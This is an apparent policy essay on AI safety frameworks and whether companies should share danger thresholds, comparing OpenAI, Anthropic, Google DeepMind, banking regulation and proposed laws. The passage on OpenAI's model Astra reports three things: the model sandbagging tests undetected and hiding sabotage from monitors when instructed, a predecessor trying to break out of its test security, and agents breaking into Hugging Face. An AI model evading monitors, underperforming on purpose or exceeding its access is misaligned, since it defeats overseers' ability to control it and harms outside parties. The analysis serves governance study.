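The monitoring begins with detectors that examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a piece of text about the size of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every run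 in which models used tools.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", but it is a smaller share of the company's total computing because not everything needs monitoring. The expense is still substantial, and a competitor without such a rule would avoid it.

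### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI never announced a complete halt to Astra's development. On a strict reading of its framework, it should have stopped all development once it suspected that the model was Critical, and resumed only after specifying the necessary safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the rule applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and that it did not conclude Astra had done so until new protections were in place. The framework doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify whether "cannot rule out" counts as crossing the threshold.

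The framework also had no standard for the Critical level, because OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls for High and left the Critical ones for later. The company therefore worked out what Astra needed while already developing the model and preparing to release it. It restarted its largest training run four days before it publicly declared Astra Critical. Outsiders had no earlier standard for judging whether it was ready.

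In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. But it announced the revision on 18 August, after its tests had already raised the possibility that Astra had reached that threshold. According to Constantin, the company said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building.

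There was also a dispute about who was applying the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built a series of attacks that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

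OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added filters, monitoring and stricter treatment of accounts it considered risky.

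OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, with plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. A strict response can therefore also harm security.

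The other danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though a model might also behave well because it recognised the test.

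OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI had no comparable evidence from ordinary use, and its tests suggested that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But monitoring was one of the main protections OpenAI had added, so the difficulty of monitoring Astra weakens the case that the safeguards were sufficient.

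The release came 27 days after the first warning, which was long enough for OpenAI to make real changes. The company also disclosed more about its decisions than its rule required. But OpenAI itself decided what the Critical standard was, whether Astra met it and when training could resume. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

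### The same model at Anthropic or Google

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would not have required a halt if the company had built a model with Astra's cyber abilities, because the policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 had only committed Anthropic to keep investigating cyber abilities and to consider measures such as releasing a model in stages or giving some users more access than others. Anthropic could still choose to restrict a model as tightly as OpenAI did, and other rules might require it to.

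Google DeepMind has a cyber threshold, which Astra would probably cross because finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems could plausibly lead to severe harm. Under the version of the rules METR quoted, the company would then need an approved safety case before release, and it recommends level 2 security for the weights. It has no higher cyber level that would automatically require it to halt training. Unlike its rule for AI research, its cyber rule does not require a safety case for large-scale internal use.

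OpenAI therefore had the strictest written response of the three, though it applied the rule loosely. If Anthropic had reached this level of ability first, it could have kept training without breaking any cyber rule in its framework. Google DeepMind could have done the same if it judged its protections adequate.

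## When is one common threshold safer than several different ones?

OpenAI's written rule on dangerous cyber abilities is stricter than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's, but it will achieve little if a rival releases a similar model. States that stayed closed while their neighbours reopened had much the same problem. A common threshold is more likely to be safer if one company's decisions strongly affect everyone else, and less likely if it leads every company to make the same mistake.

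### Does one company's looser rule endanger others?

A company's looser rule can harm people who have never dealt with the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents. OpenAI was still testing the models, so a common rule on internal testing might have prevented the break-in, but a common threshold for release would not have.

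The evidence on deliberate misuse is mostly forecasts. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. The paper makes nine predictions about how the first one may occur. Nobody can yet estimate how much one company's looser threshold would raise the likelihood of such an attack. For the pandemic, by contrast, researchers could estimate how many cases in the Irish border counties came from weaker control in Northern Ireland.

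Looser rules also put pressure on rivals. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it blamed its competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

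A company that already wants to loosen its rules has a reason to blame its rivals. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who points out that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI's pauses in August also suggest that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. But Anthropic gave up a specific promise, which is stronger evidence of pressure than a general complaint about the race. Some of the pressure comes from abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", so a threshold shared only by American companies would not remove that pressure.

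Open weights spread danger most directly, because if one company publishes a model that helps novices make a weapon, attackers can use that model and ignore every other company's filters. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released two open models, acknowledges that releasing weights is irreversible. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers say open models are helping China close the gap with the United States, so the most capable open model may come from a company outside any American agreement.

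There is less evidence of actual harm from open weights. In October 2026, developers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people called it "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his support for open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. But many disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding and fixing flaws, and the disclosures don't show how much open models contributed. Thinking Machines Lab argues that open models let many more people do safety research and inspect how developers trained them. A strict common threshold would sacrifice some of these benefits.

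### Where the comparison with reopening fails

Companies, like states, can therefore endanger people outside their control, but the comparison is weaker in other respects. There are far fewer companies than states, which should make an agreement easier to reach but makes the effects of different rules much harder to measure. Holtz and colleagues had data from 2,502 counties. With six companies that differ in size, products and customers, no statistical method could separate the effect of a threshold from everything else.

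The companies also sell to the same customers. A governor who kept restaurants closed for two more weeks faced angry owners, but a company that holds back a model may lose business to a rival for years. The company therefore has a stronger reason than the governor had to interpret a doubtful test result in its own favour.

Governors could close restaurants again if infections rose, and a company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But it cannot recall weights that it has published or that thieves have stolen, so the threshold has to be right before the weights get out.

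The results of a mistake may also take much longer to appear than they did in reopening. Reopening affected hospital admissions within weeks, whereas severe attacks using AI would be rare and might come years after a release. Suppose a loose threshold leads to one severe attack every ten years on average, and a strict threshold leads to one every twenty. The chance of five years without an attack is 61 percent under the loose threshold and 78 percent under the strict one. Five years without an attack would be very weak evidence about which threshold was safer.

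Finally, AI developers have no agreed count of harm and no record comparable to COVID-19 deaths, which epidemiologists counted, though they disagreed about the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists as one of the field's open questions how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

The reopening record is still useful because it shows how officials interpreted, bent and mismeasured their own criteria, and companies have similar opportunities to do so. It cannot show how much harm a looser AI threshold would cause. The theory of shared risks is a better guide to that, though it depends on assumptions nobody has tested on AI companies.

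### Weakest links and best shots

A public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the total was the sum of what each person contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some goods depend on the smallest contribution and others on the largest. If *xᵢ* is what each of *n* people contributes, the total *X* is

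- *x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ* for an ordinary public good
- the smallest *xᵢ* for a weakest-link good
- the largest *xᵢ* for a best-shot good

If each farmer maintains one stretch of a flood wall, the wall is a weakest-link good, because the water comes over the lowest stretch. A vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, because the best laboratory's success can protect everyone.

Each region's lockdown mostly added to the total protection, and Holtz and colleagues modelled lockdowns that way. Protection against misuse of AI is closer to a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can choose the company with the poorest safeguards. Accident risks add up, because each company that runs poorly contained agents adds its own. Developing a better test for dangerous abilities is a best-shot problem, because every company can use the test once one of them publishes it.

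Hirshleifer showed that people provide too little of an ordinary public good. The shortfall is much smaller for weakest-link goods such as a flood wall, because a farmer who neglects his stretch floods his own field and cannot rely on his neighbours' efforts to save him. It is larger than for ordinary goods when the good is best-shot, such as a vaccine, because a laboratory can wait for another to invent it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed these predictions in experiments with people.

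This might suggest that AI companies would keep up good safeguards without much help, but commercial rivalry can change the result. Suppose two companies choose between strong and weak safeguards. Strong safeguards cost a company 2. If both choose them, each gains protection worth 5, but if either chooses weak ones, neither is protected. The table shows a company's payoff from each choice, first without competition and then when a company with weak safeguards takes customers worth 4 from a stricter rival.

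| Company's choice | Rival strong, no competition | Rival weak, no competition | Rival strong, with competition | Rival weak, with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| Weak | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without competition, each company does best by matching the other, so they need only a common threshold and a way to check that both are keeping to it. With competition, each company does better with weak safeguards whatever its rival does, so both choose them and end up with 0 instead of 3. A company that breaks an agreement to stay strict gains 1, so a penalty greater than 1 would keep both companies strict.

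The example assumes that each company cares a good deal about the danger. If an attack would mostly hurt outsiders, protection might be worth only 1 to the company, and it would choose weak safeguards even without a competitor. A common threshold with no penalty for breaking it would do little to change that choice.

A common threshold also would not solve the best-shot problem of developing better tests. To solve that, companies need to share the cost, as they did when the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial with 153 novices.

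### The unilateralist's curse

Even companies that cared only about the public good would release too many dangerous models if each decided alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic member decides whether it happens. In 1859, for example, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits, reportedly because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not, but his decision alone was enough to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland.

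In their model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful action is good, the chance that at least one of them does is

*1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about half. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish and the estimates are correct on average, because the person with the highest estimate decides the outcome.

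People who cannot consult one another can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should act only if their estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 when two people could act, or above 1 when four could, instead of merely above zero. By this reasoning, a company should raise its own standard as more rivals develop similar models, at least until one of them releases its model. The argument is weaker after a release, which is when competitor clauses apply, because much of the harm may then be unavoidable.

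The group can also share its evidence, take a majority vote or let one member decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias towards acting, because the most optimistic member would no longer get their way automatically. A common judge of AI models could therefore help even if it were no wiser than the companies.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, argues that the historical record favours people who act without permission.

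Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged dissent so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction. Neither answer proves that unilateral action did more harm than good, but the second matters for AI. A company that thinks its model is safe faces commercial pressure to release it, so the curse has no strong bias towards caution to correct.

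### Three ways to judge six models

Suppose six companies each have a dangerous model, and each has a 0.1 chance of misjudging its model as safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all six judge correctly is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The chance that at least one company releases a dangerous model is therefore 0.47.

If all six companies instead rely on one shared test with the same 0.1 chance of error, the chance of a dangerous release falls to 0.1. But when the test is wrong, all six release together.

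In a third design, six independent assessors examine every model, and any one of them can stop it. A dangerous model gets through only if all six misjudge it. If each has a 0.1 chance of doing so, the probability is one in a million. But if each assessor also has a 0.1 chance of wrongly stopping a safe model, the panel stops 47 percent of safe models.

| Design | Chance of any dangerous release | Average number of dangerous releases | Safe models stopped |
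|---|---|---|---|
| Each company judges its own model | 47 percent | 0.6 | 10 percent |
| One shared test | 10 percent | 0.6 | 10 percent |
| Six assessors, any of whom can stop a model | 0.0006 percent | 0.000006 | 47 percent |

Separate judgment and the shared test lead to the same average number of dangerous releases, so the choice between them depends on how harm grows with the number of releases. If the first release does nearly all the damage, as it might with open weights, the shared test is almost five times safer. If every release adds the same harm, the two are equally safe.

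Separate judgment is safer if six simultaneous failures are much worse than six failures at different times. If harm grows with the square of the number of dangerous models released at once, the average harm is 0.9 when companies judge separately and 3.6 when they share a test. Simultaneous failures could be much worse if defenders can cope with one dangerous model but not six, or if customers have no safe model to switch to. Similarly, the CDC's faulty test kit caused so much trouble because laboratories had no approved alternative.

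The calculation so far assumes that companies ignore one another's releases. If all the others instead follow the first company to release, separate judgment produces six dangerous releases 47 percent of the time. The average number of dangerous releases rises from 0.6 to 2.8, and separate judgment is then worse than a common threshold on every measure. Competitor clauses make companies more likely to follow a rival, though a company could also do so without one.

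The panel would stop 47 percent of safe models because the most pessimistic assessor decides, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Stopping so many safe models would be a serious loss, because some of them would be useful for medicine or for finding software flaws. Companies would also have good reason to lobby against such a panel.

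Requiring more than one objection reduces this cost considerably:

| Objections needed to stop a model | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 percent | 47 percent |
| 2 | 0.006 percent | 11 percent |
| 3 | 0.13 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 4 | 1.6 percent | 0.13 percent |

If it takes three objections to block a release, the panel makes both kinds of mistake far less often than a single assessor, who makes each 10 percent of the time. A sensible panel might block the publication of weights on one or two objections but require three to block a release the company could reverse.

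### When everyone makes the same mistake

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the judges decide independently. Suppose instead that in some cases all six share a blind spot and reach the same verdict, while in the rest they judge independently. Each judge is still wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Share of cases with a common verdict | At least one of six is wrong | All six are wrong |
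|---|---|---|
| None | 47 percent | 0.0001 percent |
| A tenth | 43 percent | 1 percent |
| Half | 28 percent | 5 percent |
| All | 10 percent | 10 percent |

When companies judge their own models, one company's mistake is enough for a dangerous release. Correlated mistakes therefore make it less likely that any company releases a dangerous model, but more likely that several do at once. With the panel, correlation makes a dangerous release more likely, because all six assessors must be wrong for one to happen. If each assessor misses a dangerous model a tenth of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all six miss it is one in a million. That chance rises to one in a hundred if they share a single verdict in just a tenth of cases.

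Correlation also makes the single veto harder to justify. If a tenth of cases get a common verdict, a panel that requires three objections releases 1.1 percent of dangerous models, compared with 1 percent under a single veto, but it stops only 2.4 percent of safe models, compared with 43 percent.

Software engineers discovered long ago that separate teams do not make independent mistakes. They had hoped to build very reliable systems by running several versions of a program and letting the majority decide. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately developed programs fail independently, using 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written from the same specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version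 was extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

AI models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models that graded others tended to overrate those less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Companies that use AI to grade their danger tests could therefore overlook the same problems.

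*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such findings depend on what counts as independence. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard, and two models each miss 40 percent of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Each model is wrong on 20 percent of all questions, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4 percent. But even if their errors on the hard questions are unrelated, both are wrong on 8 percent, because some questions are harder than others. The cause matters to a researcher who wants to blame shared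 training data, but a safety panel would miss twice as many dangers as it expected either way.

None of these studies examined companies' safety teams. But the teams use some of the same question sets and face the same gaps in biological knowledge, so their judgments are probably much less independent than assumed in the numbers above. A seventh team using the same methods would help little. A panel would gain more from assessors who work differently, such as one who runs laboratory trials and another who examines the model's internal activity.

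### How a common banking rule went wrong

Bank regulation offers a check on these arguments, because countries have shared rules for decades and have seen them fail. The Basel Accords, first agreed in 1988, are international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Capital is the bank's own money, which absorbs its losses. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that the accords helped to turn an American housing problem into a worldwide crisis in 2008. They required more capital for assets that regulators thought riskier, as her simplified figures show:

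| What a bank did with $1,000 | Capital it needed |
|---|---|
| Lent it to a business | $80 |
| Lent it to a home buyer | $40 |
| Bought highly rated securities backed by home loans | $16 |
| Bought US government bonds | $0 |

With $40 of capital, a bank could make $1,000 of home loans or buy $2,500 of securities backed by such loans. Banks in many countries therefore had the same reason to buy the same securities. When American borrowers began to default, banks far from the United States had trouble too. In January 2007, short-term debt programmes of the kind that later collapsed held $1.2 trillion in debt, and close to half of their sponsors were foreign.

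Romano's best evidence is that banks held more of these securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds did. She concludes that investors outside the Basel rules did not think the securities worth buying. That is plausible, but banks also created such securities and held them until they could sell them. Romano acknowledges that banks might have copied one another without a common rule, and that American regulators could have demanded more capital on their own. The rule probably made the crisis worse, though it is hard to say by how much.

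Romano objects to some common rules more than others. A simple limit on how much a bank can borrow, whatever it buys, would not push all banks into the same assets. An AI rule built on one exam is more like the capital table, because companies could train their models to do badly on that exam without making them safer. A rule requiring outsiders to test each model with methods they choose themselves would be harder to game.

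Goodhart and Wagner (2012) shared Romano's worry about similarity. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, they warned that the largest banks had become very alike and that the revised accord, Basel III, did not address this danger.

Economists who model competition between regulators make the opposite case. *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) finds that separate regulators set standards too low because each ignores the effects on other countries. A central regulator corrects this but loses flexibility if it must treat every country alike. An earlier version, *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001), suggests that countries are more likely to adopt a central regulator if they are similar and their financial systems are closely connected. *Bank capital regulation* (Haritchabalet,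 Lepetit and colleagues, 2017) also finds that central rules are important when spillovers between regions are large.

The leading AI companies build similar products for the same customers, and their spillovers could be very large, so these models suggest that a common standard would be safer for them. However, the models are theoretical and don't estimate how much safer it would be. Their conclusion is also compatible with Romano's, because competition mainly makes each regulator less strict, while Romano's example concerns everyone using the same faulty measure. AI companies could share a minimum level of safety and still measure it in several ways.

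### Could a common threshold keep up?

A common threshold could also preserve a mistake after the evidence has changed. In the 1980s home loans went mostly to people with good credit, so the Basel rules reasonably treated them as safer than business loans. By the mid-2000s lenders were giving mortgages to people with poor credit, but the rules still treated those loans as safe. Changing the rules required agreement among many countries, and Romano suspects this discouraged regulators from trying. She also cites a survey that found ten definitions and 31 measures of risk to the whole financial system, which makes choosing one for everybody look premature.

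The science of AI testing is at least as unsettled, and models improve much faster than mortgages change. A common threshold should therefore have an expiry date, so that the companies sharing it must renew or revise it. A handful of companies could probably do this faster than the Basel Committee, which has members from 28 jurisdictions. Separate rules can also become outdated. OpenAI had to revise its framework after it became possible that Astra had already crossed the Critical threshold.

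Different rules could in principle show which work best. Romano cites a 2004 experiment in which American regulators relaxed a restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for randomly chosen companies. The harm that managers had predicted did not appear, and the regulators changed the rule. They could learn this because share prices respond quickly and there are thousands of companies' shares to compare.

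Varying danger tests is a better way to learn than varying release thresholds. Experimenting with release thresholds would be reckless because it could lead to an attack, but researchers can compare tests without releasing any models. They could give the same models several tests and check which best predicted how much the models helped novices in a laboratory.

Romano also proposes a way to allow exceptions, first set out in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*. A country could depart from the Basel rules if other regulators reviewed and approved its plan. They would then monitor the results and withdraw permission if the departure increased risk to the whole financial system. An AI company with a better biology test could similarly get permission to use it. This process would work poorly for open weights, however, because withdrawing permission would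 not bring back weights already released.

### Floor or ceiling?

A minimum standard can become a maximum if everyone treats it as sufficient, but banking suggests that this is not inevitable. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, note that several countries have set capital standards above those of Basel III. In their model, countries acting separately can set stricter standards than they would together, a "race to the top".

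AI companies may have less reason to exceed a common minimum than governments that regulate banks. When a bank fails, taxpayers in its own country often pay, so that country's government benefits from stricter rules. An AI company would suffer only part of the harm from an attack that used its model. A low common minimum could also give a company a good excuse to abandon its own stricter rules.

The level of the floor therefore matters a great deal. *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation* finds that common rules help weaker regulators, while stronger regulators do better when they can choose their own. A floor below what the most careful companies already do could still improve the others. To protect the careful companies' standards too, the agreement would need to stop them from citing the floor as a reason to weaken those standards.

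### Who writes the rule, and who applies it?

The companies or governments that write a common rule can shape it to favour themselves. The Basel definition of core capital included items that Romano considers poor protection against losses but that banks from influential countries commonly held. Counting deferred tax assets helped Japanese banks, counting rights to collect mortgage payments helped American ones, and counting minority stakes in other financial firms helped French and German ones. If the largest AI companies wrote a common threshold, they might choose tests that suited their own models or that smaller rivals could not afford.

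Separate rules are also open to industry influence, since each company already writes its own. A single rule makes the committee that sets it more valuable to influence, but journalists and researchers can watch one committee more easily than twelve. I expect the result to depend mostly on whether people outside the industry have real votes on that committee.

Common rules should also make companies easier to compare, but only if the same kind of judge applies them. *Inconsistent regulators* studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns inspecting under identical rules. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. If AI companies each applied a common threshold to their own models, their judgments could differ just as much.

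Having several supervisors can also cause delay. *Fixing the fracture*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), describes how poor coordination between two federal agencies let problems grow at Washington Mutual, which in 2008 became the largest bank failure in American history. Some people see a benefit in overlapping supervisors, because a bank that fears the strict one may speak more freely to the lenient one. An AI company might likewise tell a friendly evaluator about a problem it would hide from a regulator, but somebody would still need clear authority to stop the release.

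## Who is trying to set shared criteria, and what would they share?

By early December 2026, three American states, the European Union, members of Congress, the White House and the companies had adopted or proposed shared criteria for dangerous AI models. Most of these efforts would give the companies common paperwork or a common kind of verifier. Few would set a common danger threshold, and none of those in force appears to do so.

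### What the laws make common

| Law or code | Legal status | What it makes common |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A definition of catastrophic risk, published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Published frameworks, yearly independent audits from 2028 |
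| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Measurable risk tiers, which each company defines |

SB 53 leaves the danger thresholds to the developers. The law's numerical cutoffs, for computing operations used in training and for annual revenue, only determine which models and companies it covers.

New York and Illinois followed California's approach, with some stricter terms. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in New York. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers. But if auditors check a company against its own framework, a company with lax thresholds could get a perfect report.

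The differences between the three states matter less than differences between states did in 2020. A restaurant in Georgia had to follow only Georgia's rules, but a company that sells its model nationwide has to follow all three states' laws. If it must tell New York about an incident within 72 hours, California's longer deadline makes little difference. On reporting and audits, the strictest state can set a minimum standard for the whole industry without any agreement between the states.

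California still has to decide how its law will work in practice. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others lists three early choices: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The second choice could do most to make thresholds comparable. If California made every company state the baseline against which it measures uplift, for example, outsiders could see which company was stricter, even though each still chose its own cut-off.

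The report also recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Few people could do this work. Since contributing to the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

The EU's code comes closest to regulating the cut-off itself. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign must normally define measurable tiers of model capability for each severe risk they identify. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached, so companies have to define their next threshold in advance.

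The code's requirement that tiers be measurable is an improvement on a vague promise to be careful, but each company still chooses the levels. Suppose one company sets its top biological tier at a 20 percent success rate for novices on a laboratory task, and another sets it at 60 percent. Both tiers are measurable, so both could meet that requirement. A model that helped 40 percent of novices succeed would be in the top tier at the first company but not the second. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, though the AI Act still applies to it.

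### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals that go further than the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described them on 4 December, when none had become law.

| Proposal | Status | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Revised bill | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Bill | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
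| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside the companies, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block a dangerous model. States could keep stricter laws, so the federal rules would be a common minimum.

Under the MONITOR Act, an unclear test result would delay a release, whereas AI companies can now go ahead despite one. The regulator would have to decide how much evidence was enough, and that decision would become the common cut-off even if Congress never specified one.

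If the government could block models but had set no binding standards, companies would learn where the cut-off was mainly by watching which models the regulator stopped. With only a few major releases a year, that could take a long time, and a company that guessed wrong would already have spent the money to train its model.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. This delay is a problem because the models that persuaded Congress to act might be long out of date by the time a regulator began work. Claude Opus 4, for example, was new 18 months before December 2026. The delay does give the government time to hire qualified people, but some of the measures could surely start sooner.

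The politics are also difficult. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the principles in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and he called consensus elusive.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long wanted a federal law. In a June 2025 New York Times essay, he asked Congress and the White House for a national transparency standard that would require developers to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Like SB 53, the standard would have made the companies easier to compare while letting them set their own thresholds. Amodei has since gone further, and Duball describes him as the loudest voice for slowing frontier development.

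Courts may set some common standards before Congress does. OpenAI faces a class-action suit in California over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. If judges rule on what a careful developer should have done, every company will have to pay attention. But a court usually rules after someone has been harmed, and one case about a hacked company would offer little guidance on biological weapons.

### A hazard scale modelled on nuclear sites

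*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that circulated in November, proposes the most complete set of shared criteria. It has no legal force. Federal agencies would define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires, and federal examiners would check whether companies had those safeguards in place. Companies would then share all five parts of the gating criterion.

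The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write them together, test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and buildings, and review safeguards while a model was still in development. The paper limits the examiners' job to national security, so they would not control what a chatbot may discuss or how a company runs its business.

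The paper takes its scale from two older systems, and the difference between them matters for AI. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. Inspectors can measure that amount, and the physics linking it to possible harm is well understood. AI developers have no comparable quantity, because training computation is a poor guide to danger.

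Biosafety levels are a better model. Laboratories use them to decide which precautions a germ requires, from ordinary good practice at level 1 to sealed suits at level 4. Experts consider how easily the germ spreads, how sick it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Their judgments can differ, but laboratories across the country still handle the same germ in much the same way. An AI scale could work like this even without a single number for danger.

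Germs are easier to classify than AI models in that experts have more time to do it. Ebola virus needs the same precautions year after year, so experts can correct their mistakes. An AI model may be obsolete within months, and a company can change the model's abilities by giving it new tools. Examiners inside the companies could keep up with these changes much better than a committee that meets twice a year.

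Six months is a short deadline for agencies that would have to settle questions the companies have not, such as the baseline for uplift and how certain a tester must be. Still, a rough scale revised every few months could be more useful than a polished one in 2029. According to the paper, courts find it harder to determine liability when no agreed standards exist, so even a rough scale could help judges.

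The paper's strictest rules would apply to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before deployment, and would have to disclose known risks to the government. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil penalties. Government buyers could write terms like these into their contracts, which might be quicker than passing a law for the whole industry.

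### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

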